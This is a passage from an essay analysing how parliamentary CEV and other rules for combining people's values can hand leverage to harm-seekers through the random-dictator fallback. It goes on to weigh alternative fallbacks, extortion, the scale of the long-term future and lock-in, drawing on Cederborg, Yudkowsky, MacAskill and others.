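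A delegate that can't reach a deal votes for whatever the person it represents wants most. The delegates therefore expect that if talks fail, one person chosen at random will decide everything. No delegate accepts a deal that is worse for its person than this fallback, which is called the random-dictator baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, add that a party that would gain little from a deal is in a stronger position than one that badly needs it.

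### One vote in ten

Imagine ten parties with one vote each. Nine are ordinary and the tenth is a harm-seeker. An ordinary party gets a payoff of 1 if it wins the draw, 0.5 if another ordinary party wins, and −H if the harm-seeker wins. A payoff of 0 is as good as an empty future. Before the draw, an ordinary party can expect

0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 × H = 0.5 − 0.1H.

Suppose the nine could agree on a compromise that gives the harm-seeker nothing and is worth 0.8 to each of them. To avoid the lottery, each would give up to the difference between 0.8 and the lottery's expected payoff.

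How much of this the harm-seeker gets depends on how the parties bargain. The standard solution in bargaining theory, called the Nash solution, is the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the fallback. Suppose winning the draw is worth 1 to the harm-seeker and losing is worth nothing. Suppose also that it wants things besides suffering, so controlling the whole future without hurting anyone would be worth 0.9 to it. The last column of the table gives the share of the future it would control under the Nash solution, on the condition that it hurts nobody.

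| H | Ordinary party's expected payoff from the lottery | Most it would give up to avoid the lottery | Harm-seeker's share of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 14% |
| 10 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 100 | −9.5 | 10.3 | 100% |

If H is above 5, an ordinary party would rather have an empty future than face the lottery. When H is 100, the other nine parties give the harm-seeker everything, even though it has only one vote in ten.

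Newberry and Ord argued that a moral parliament resists fanaticism because a theory's influence depends on its number of delegates, so the theory can't gain influence by treating every decision as enormously important. That holds for the stakes a delegate sees for its own side, but a harm-seeker gains from the stakes it creates for the other delegates, and counting delegates doesn't limit those.

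The nine also make concessions to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. If they ignored the harm-seeker and all voted for their own compromise, they would win by nine votes to one. They concede only because the designers told them a lottery would decide the outcome.

### Fanatics who would settle for less

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg describes a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise unless most of the heretics' delegates agree to vote for a lesser one. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designs them so that this heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments every one of them for 10^15 years. The heretics' delegates agree because the AI could devise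 something far worse, and they would rather accept the lesser punishment for certain than face even a small chance of the worse one.

A reader thought these numbers distracted from the argument and suggested that the same thing could happen with five people, one of them a sadist, and a choice between cake and spanking.

The example assumes that the fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of the lesser one, which Cederborg states but doesn't dwell on. Suppose H is 100 and the lesser punishment is a hundredth as bad for the heretics as the maximum, but half as satisfying to each fanatic. Each fanatic gets 0.5 from the deal, compared with an expected 0.1 from the lottery. The heretics get −1 from the deal, compared with an expected −9.5, so both sides accept it.

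Now suppose the fanatic's satisfaction grows in proportion to the victims' suffering. He won't accept less than a tenth of the maximum punishment, which is worth −10 to the heretics, so they prefer the lottery. No deal is possible, so the fanatic votes for hell and loses nine to one. Cederborg says the greatest advantage goes to whoever wants to hurt the others as much as possible, but this is true only of people who will accept less than the maximum harm. That narrows the criticism but doesn't answer it, because many retributivists might well be satisfied with less than the worst torment an AI could invent.

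### Yudkowsky's note

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. He calls people with such preferences "spoilants" and supposes that they make up 1% of the population. They want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If every other possible winner of the lottery would create a heaven worth 1, the remaining 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Because this is less than zero, they would surrender all their resources to escape the lottery, and so the spoilants, Yudkowsky writes, "can steal the entire future".

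He considers this more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't smart enough to implement CEV, and that ordinary humans probably shouldn't try in any case.

Yudkowsky specifies that spoilants want the harm for its own sake, not as a tactic. An earlier online discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, raised the question of blackmail between delegates. A rule against blackmail wouldn't help with spoilants, because a spoilant doesn't have to threaten anybody. Its delegate votes sincerely for what the spoilant wants, and the other delegates offer concessions to change that vote.

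The problem was easy to miss because Bostrom designed the parliament for moral theories. Cederborg notes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that it would be very surprising to find someone who half believes two theories, one of which demands that the AI hurt the other. Among billions of people, however, some certainly want others hurt.

### Other ways of counting everyone

Replacing the lottery with majority rule can still lead to extreme harm. Cederborg considers any rule that meets the Condorcet criterion, which says that an option must win if it would beat every other option in a one-to-one vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and have a slight preference for the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Their option would beat every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI would torture almost half of humanity to satisfy that slight preference.

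Narrow majorities in ordinary politics rarely attempt anything like this, because the minority would resist and the majority doesn't care enough to risk a civil war. A powerful enough AI would remove that risk. Under Bostrom's imaginary lottery, the 51% would drop the idea, since the minority would seem to have a 49% chance of deciding everything. The lottery protects a large minority from a spiteful majority, but it also gives a small group of fanatics their power over everyone else.

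A different method scores every option for each person, puts the scores on a common scale and chooses the option with the highest total. To give everyone an equal say, the designers could stretch or shrink each person's scores until everyone's scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. Cederborg imagines a person, Bob, who gives the top score to one option and the lowest to all the others. All but one of his scores are identical, so their variance is tiny and the designers would have to stretch them enormously.

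If there are N options, the stretched gap between Bob's favourite and all the others is about √N. Someone who thinks half of the options are good and half are bad has a gap of 2. With a million options, Bob's gap is 1,000, so he can match the votes of about 500 people who think his favourite is one of the bad ones. To outvote eight billion people, he would need about 2.6 × 10^20 options. An AI that could choose among all possible designs for its successor would have far more options than that, so Bob would get whatever he wanted, including the torture of everyone else.

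Bob would have little power over a choice between ten options. His gap would be about 3.3, and two opponents could outvote him. But someone would have to narrow the possible futures to ten, and that person would have much of the power Bob had lost.

Delegates could also keep the lottery but vote only for Pareto improvements, changes that leave nobody worse off. That would rule out hell, which is worse for the people in it. Cederborg objects that in a population of billions, it would also rule out everything else. A fanatic may consider himself worse off whenever a heretic goes unpunished, while punishment makes the heretic worse off. Even an AI that does nothing might be ruled out, because someone who believes that any being powerful enough to punish sin must do so could think an idle AI worse than no AI.

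### Wishes about other people

The Pareto rule leaves no improvements on the list because it counts a fanatic's displeasure at other people's lives as a loss to him. If it counted only what happens to each person, the fanatic could not veto leaving a heretic unpunished, and some improvements would probably remain. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice would have a similar effect on the lottery, since a delegate who could not vote for hell could not trade that vote for concessions.

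Cederborg proposes a narrower rule of this kind. The AI would ignore a preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or that person approves of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to see heretics in hell would have no effect on the negotiations. An inquisitor might claim to be concerned for the heretic's soul, but Cederborg says that any common-sense reading of the rule would exclude his preference anyway.

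His rule has a more serious gap, since it protects only the people whose wishes the AI takes into account. A harm-seeker could ask to torment newly created minds just to make them suffer, without mentioning Steve. If Steve cares about such minds, his delegate still has a reason to make concessions. To close this gap, the designers would have to extend the protection to every being that can suffer.

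Cederborg shows that the problem arises even if every delegate is a perfect representative. Better extrapolation would help only if it removed the wish to harm. If delegates knew the lottery was imaginary, they could safely ignore the harm-seeker, but a majority could then ignore everyone else's delegates too.

One reviewer of the original post doubted that a superintelligent AI's real goals would ever be as clean and easy to analyse as parliamentary CEV. That seems a fair doubt about what engineers will build, but it is less reassuring for people negotiating a settlement, because they have to write explicit rules for what happens if they fail to agree.

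### Changing the fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several fallbacks that a bargaining theory could use instead of a random dictator. Each party could measure its gains from its own worst possible outcome, or from what happens if nobody acts. The designers could also keep the random dictator but guarantee everyone a minimum that the dictator has to respect.

The next table shows the Nash solution for the same ten parties under each of these fallbacks. The protected minimum is 0, so a harm-seeker who wins the draw may take everything but may not hurt anyone. If nothing changes, each ordinary party gets 0.4 and the harm-seeker gets 0.1.

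| Fallback | Harm-seeker's share if H = 0 | If H = 10 | If H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 14% | 26% | 100% |
| Each party's worst outcome | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Random dictator with a protected minimum | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Nothing changes | 15% | 15% | 15% |

With the last two fallbacks, the harm-seeker gains nothing from wanting to do more harm. It still gets slightly more than a tenth of the future, but it would get the same share if the worst it wanted was to leave everyone else with nothing.

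Parties who want to give everyone a share and restrict its use have to make sure that the minimum applies to the fallback if talks collapse, as well as to the final deal. In the first row, the harm-seeker takes the whole future and then hurts nobody, so a ban on torture in the final deal would not reduce its share. The other parties give up their shares because the fallback would allow torture.

The status quo is a less attractive fallback than it looks. If some parties own slaves when the talks begin, they can refuse every reform until the others buy them out. The slaves, who would gain the most from a deal, have the weakest position. Anyone who is comfortable now would have the same advantage as the slave owners, whether or not they want to hurt anyone.

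Designers can choose the fallback only if they can enforce it. If the real alternative to agreement is a war that the harm-seeker has a 10% chance of winning, the parties face something close to the random-dictator lottery, whatever rules they adopt. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. These could make a breakdown less terrible, but the Center describes them as making conflict less damaging "without shifting bargaining power", so they would not be designed to remove the harm-seeker's advantage.

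The contributors' veto in Yudkowsky's proposal might catch such an outcome and lead to a second attempt without the harm-seekers, if the contributors weren't harm-seekers themselves. Cederborg doesn't want to rely on such checks. He points out that a veto by an extrapolated person may fail if the designers define extrapolation badly, and that it doesn't help them decide what to aim for.

### Whether groups are the real problem

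Cederborg thinks that repairing the fallback would miss the underlying flaw. In his view, any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous to individuals, because what a group wants is not the same as what is good for its members. He compares the members to the cells of a man called Gregg, who wants to upload his mind to a computer and would rather not leave his old body alive. An AI that did what Gregg wanted would kill all his cells, and nobody would conclude that it had misunderstood him.

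The comparison is a good answer to people who assume that humanity as a whole would object to torture, because humanity has no single will until somebody chooses a rule for combining people's wishes. But Cederborg defines a group AI so that it no longer counts as one if individuals have real influence over its goals for them, which makes his conclusion partly a matter of definition. People could still decide most questions together while a protected minimum ruled out some outcomes, and he modifies the parliament in roughly this way.

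Seth Herd, a commenter on the same post, agreed that people should analyse such proposals well before using them, but thought developers were unlikely to build any. He expected the first very capable systems to follow instructions, partly because the people building them would rather serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replied that this only postpones the question, since whoever controls an obedient AI may later use it to build one that acts for all of humanity. Yudkowsky's plan also assumed that a more limited system would come first.

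Another commenter argued that combining thousands of people's values requires value-laden choices about how to settle their disagreements, so the designer ends up with "a society of you". The commenter is right that no fallback is neutral. The harm-seeker would favour the lottery without a minimum, while slaveholders would prefer to keep things as they are. But this does not make all designs equally biased, because a protected minimum and a random dictator treat the harm-seeker's victims very differently. Agreeing to include everyone does not settle whether the harm-seeker will get 13% of the future or all of it. Negotiating over the fallback would require another fallback in case those talks failed, so somebody has to choose one on moral grounds before the bargaining starts.

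## Whether scale and permanence change the argument

Locke, Mill and Rawls mostly had in mind states where an intolerant sect could do only limited damage and a later government could repeal a bad law. If people divide up the long-term future, one group could hold more territory than all the states in history combined, and others might never be able to take it back.

### How much harm a small share can do

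Suppose a harmful group holds a share s of all resources and everyone else uses theirs well. Let a unit used well be worth 1, and suppose the group does k times as much bad with each unit it holds. The value of the whole future is then

(1 − s) − ks.

If a group fills a share s of the galaxies with torture and the rest flourish, the total value is negative when a galaxy of torture is more than (1 − s)/s times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good. For a group that holds 1%, this threshold is 99. So if a galaxy of torture is 100 times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good, the group's 1% outweighs everything in the other 99%.

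The formula assumes that everyone else makes the best possible use of their share. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects humanity to fall far short of that. A sadist who designs minds to feel as much pain as possible may use his resources far more efficiently than neighbours who never try to maximise anything. If the neighbours achieve only a tenth of what they could, the threshold falls to a tenth of what the formula gives.

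| Share held by the harmful group | Threshold for k if the rest is used perfectly | Threshold for k if the rest is used a tenth as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9 |

People disagree widely about k. If someone weighs pain and pleasure equally and thinks both take the same resources to produce, k is about 1, and a group with 1% lowers the value of an otherwise perfect future from 1 to 0.98. MacAskill, allowing for his uncertainty about morality, estimates that bads such as suffering should count four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. On suffering-focused views, k is much higher. Someone who would refuse an hour of the worst torture in return for a thousand hours of bliss has a k above 1,000, and some people think no amount of happiness could make up for such an hour. Extreme suffering may also take fewer resources to produce than anything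 equally good, which would raise k.

The calculation compares the whole future with an empty one, so it doesn't settle whether to include the group. Each unit that goes to the group instead of to someone who would use it well lowers the total value by 1 + k. If the parties could refuse without losing anything, they should refuse even when k is 1. A high k matters because even a small share could then do a lot of damage.

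*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts three authoritarian states as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its output, which limits the harm they can do. But Althaus and his co-authors warn that if fanatics controlled even 1% of the accessible universe, the result could still be astronomical suffering. MacAskill's collection estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so 1% would be 200 million.

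Althaus and his co-authors add that they don't want fanatics "utterly disempowered at all cost", because this absolutism could itself lead to conflict. The arithmetic of the earlier model of exclusion and war supports them. Horror at a group's values makes losing to it look worse, as well as letting it have its 1% share, so the others shouldn't fight over the 1% if their chance of losing everything is above 1%.

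Restricting how a group uses its share would reduce the harm without a war. If k is 1,000, a group with 1% brings the total down to about −9. A ban that prevented 95% of the torture would raise the total to about 0.49, assuming the group did nothing else of value. If k is 10,000, the same ban would leave the total at about −4, so people who assign a very high k would need a ban that almost never fails.

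### When size itself matters

The formula has no term for the size of the future. If the future were a million times larger, it would contain a million times as much good and a million times as much harm, and the thresholds would stay the same. Scale changes the answer only if the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things grow at different rates.

Many people think scale and permanence change the argument. A second galaxy full of happy people may seem to add less value than the first, but a second galaxy of torture seems just as bad as the first. In an essay in the same collection, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view bounded if the value of good things can never exceed some maximum. They distinguish two ways such a view can combine goods and bads: jointly, by subtracting the bads from the goods and then applying diminishing returns to the result, or separately, by applying diminishing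 returns to each before subtracting.

To see the difference, suppose x units are worth x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 without reaching it, and measure bads on the same scale. A future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad is worth 0.9 under joint aggregation but only about 0.41 under separate aggregation. A smaller future with 5 units of good and no bad is worth about 0.83 under either method, so only joint aggregation favours the larger future.

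With separate aggregation, even a share so small that people negotiating over galaxies would normally ignore it can matter. Suppose one flourishing star system is enough to get halfway to the maximum value. Humanity could settle all 10^22 stars within its reach and still lose half the possible value because one system was full of misery.

### Threats

A party can also cause or exploit suffering without wanting it. In the Forethought essay on compromise, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, his resources go to something he doesn't value, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Ordinary trade leaves both sides better off, but here Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, whichever he chooses.

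People who care most about suffering are especially vulnerable to extortion, since an extortionist can threaten to cause whatever her target most wants to prevent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect her to threaten to cause harm more often than to withhold something good, because that gives her more leverage with the same resources. They also suspect that people with the correct moral view would make fewer threats. Such people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

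If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, they would do as much damage as a harmful group with a 1% share. The future would lose 2 percentage points of its value if goods and bads weigh equally, and its value would be negative if bads weigh 100 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether a future shaped by trade could still be "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best feasible one, if carried-out threats used a small but meaningful fraction of resources. They answer that it depends on which moral view is correct.

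| Value of good things | How goods and bads combine | Bads weigh heavily? | Is a mostly great future likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Jointly | No | Likely |
| Bounded | Jointly | Yes | Unlikely |
| Bounded | Separately | Either | Unlikely |
| Unbounded | Either | No | Uncertain |
| Unbounded | Either | Yes | Unlikely |

A small amount of carried-out threats spoils the result in the second, third and fifth rows. In the third row, the future is at best worth nothing if the limit on the disvalue of bads is at least as large as the limit on the value of goods. If bads have no limit, or a much larger one, the future is probably worse than nothing. In the fourth row, threats are less of a problem, but parties who all want as many galaxies as possible have little to gain from trade.

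Only the first row is reassuring, then, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find that kind of view hard to believe. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out some number of flourishing galaxies, and somebody adds one happy society around a single star. On this view, the addition could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Since they are unsure which view is correct, they conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

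MacAskill and Moorhouse note that making threats illegal, an obvious first step, would be hard because the line between threats and lawful requests is unclear. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her. They aren't sure that the parties could agree on a stable legal system that reliably stopped the worst threats. They also say that they haven't studied the subject in depth, so their table is best treated as a first sketch. They add that researchers publish little about threats because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

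Excluding sadists would not stop Alice, who takes no pleasure in cruelty and would pass any test of motive. A ban on inflicting extreme suffering would stop her as well as sadists, if somebody could enforce it.

### Decisions nobody can reverse

Lock-in, when nobody can reverse a decision about values, has been rare in history because rulers die and their successors want different things. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could change this. A dominant power could build an AI whose goal was to enforce a constitution, keep copies of it in many places, and regularly consult the original to make sure later versions had not drifted. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design successors who shared their values. Even without a dominant power, star systems may be so hard to attack that whoever gets them first keeps them.

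Lock-in increases the loss from wrongly including a group and the loss from wrongly excluding one. If both losses became a thousand times larger, the decision rule for uncertain judgements would give the same answer, because it depends on their ratio. But lock-in makes it more valuable to wait for better information. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the parties have misjudged a group, and either mistake would mean a loss of 10. Excluding the group now has an expected loss of 3. If fifty years of study would settle the question and the delay would lose only 1, they should wait. They wouldn't need to wait if they could easily reverse an exclusion.

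Wrongly withholding a share may also be easier to undo than wrongly granting one. Parties who withheld a galaxy can still hand it over later, but a group that has fortified a galaxy can refuse to give it back. This is a reason to grant shares slowly, with the same safeguards as for a share held in trust.

MacAskill suggests delaying the large-scale settlement of space. For example, a treaty could forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, or allow it only for science, an idea he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Restrictions could also take effect only once the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. Delay keeps almost every option open, but it doesn't help animals that are suffering now, and it gives an advantage to the first party to cheat, who may well be the least scrupulous.

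Review clauses let the parties act sooner. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, since "the earth belongs always to the living generation". As MacAskill notes, this argument fails if the living generation never dies. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped to bring countries other than the United States on board, and similar terms might reassure wary parties to a settlement. But the parties could waste huge resources competing for influence before each review. A review couldn't recover a fortified galaxy unless the parties had arranged from the start for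 someone to enforce its return.

The parties could also start with small shares. If a thousand groups each received one galaxy, together they would use only one twenty-millionth of the total, and k would have to be about 20 billion for a single harmful group to outweigh good use of everything else. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that most people would be content with a galaxy or two for their own purposes, though fanatics' moral ambitions might have no such limit. With small shares, a mistake would affect only a small fraction of the future, but one galaxy could still hold more victims than the number of people who have ever lived on Earth. The parties would therefore still need to ban torture and have a way to stop groups from expanding.

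### Who takes part in the waiting

Parties who defer a decision still have to choose who will take part in making it. If they agree to deliberate for a century before dividing the galaxies, they have to decide on the first day who joins the discussion, who can vote to end it, and who guards the galaxies in the meantime. They can't leave membership to a preliminary discussion, because that discussion would need members too. If fanatics get votes, they may vote to stop early because they think they already know the answer. Denying them votes would be an exclusion of the kind the parties hoped to postpone.

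Althaus and his co-authors accept that including many viewpoints can help people find the moral truth, or at least principles that survive criticism from all sides. They doubt that this is a reason to include people who want to eliminate dissent. But they point out that participation and influence come in degrees, so a group could take part while fixed limits ruled out some outcomes. For instance, every group might speak and vote on most questions, but no majority could permit torture or end the delay early. Such limits make the choice of members less dangerous, though the founders still have to choose the limits at the start.

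### The persecutor's argument

A sceptic can object that persecutors have always claimed the stakes were too high for toleration. An inquisitor, like the fanatic who counted a rival faith as an infinite loss, would set k at infinity, and any share for heretics would then be too large. Althaus and his co-authors describe fanatics who think "existential stakes" justify any means. Someone who warns that 1% of the universe in the wrong hands could outweigh everything else is reasoning in a similar way, and may be equally sincere.

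One answer is that the inquisitor had no good evidence that heretics sent anybody to hell, whereas a torturer has real victims. I think this answer is incomplete, because nobody can measure k and it may be hard to tell whether a digital mind suffers at all, so the argument depends most on the numbers that are hardest to check. MacAskill worries about being led astray by abstract arguments of this kind, and he doesn't recommend abandoning common sense for them, especially when they seem to call for something harmful.

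Scale does matter, since torture in 200 million galaxies would be far worse than torture in one. The history of persecution counts most against using vast stakes to justify war or to exclude people for their beliefs. It counts much less against a universal ban on torture, which in medieval Europe would have restrained the inquisitors without restricting the heretics' beliefs.
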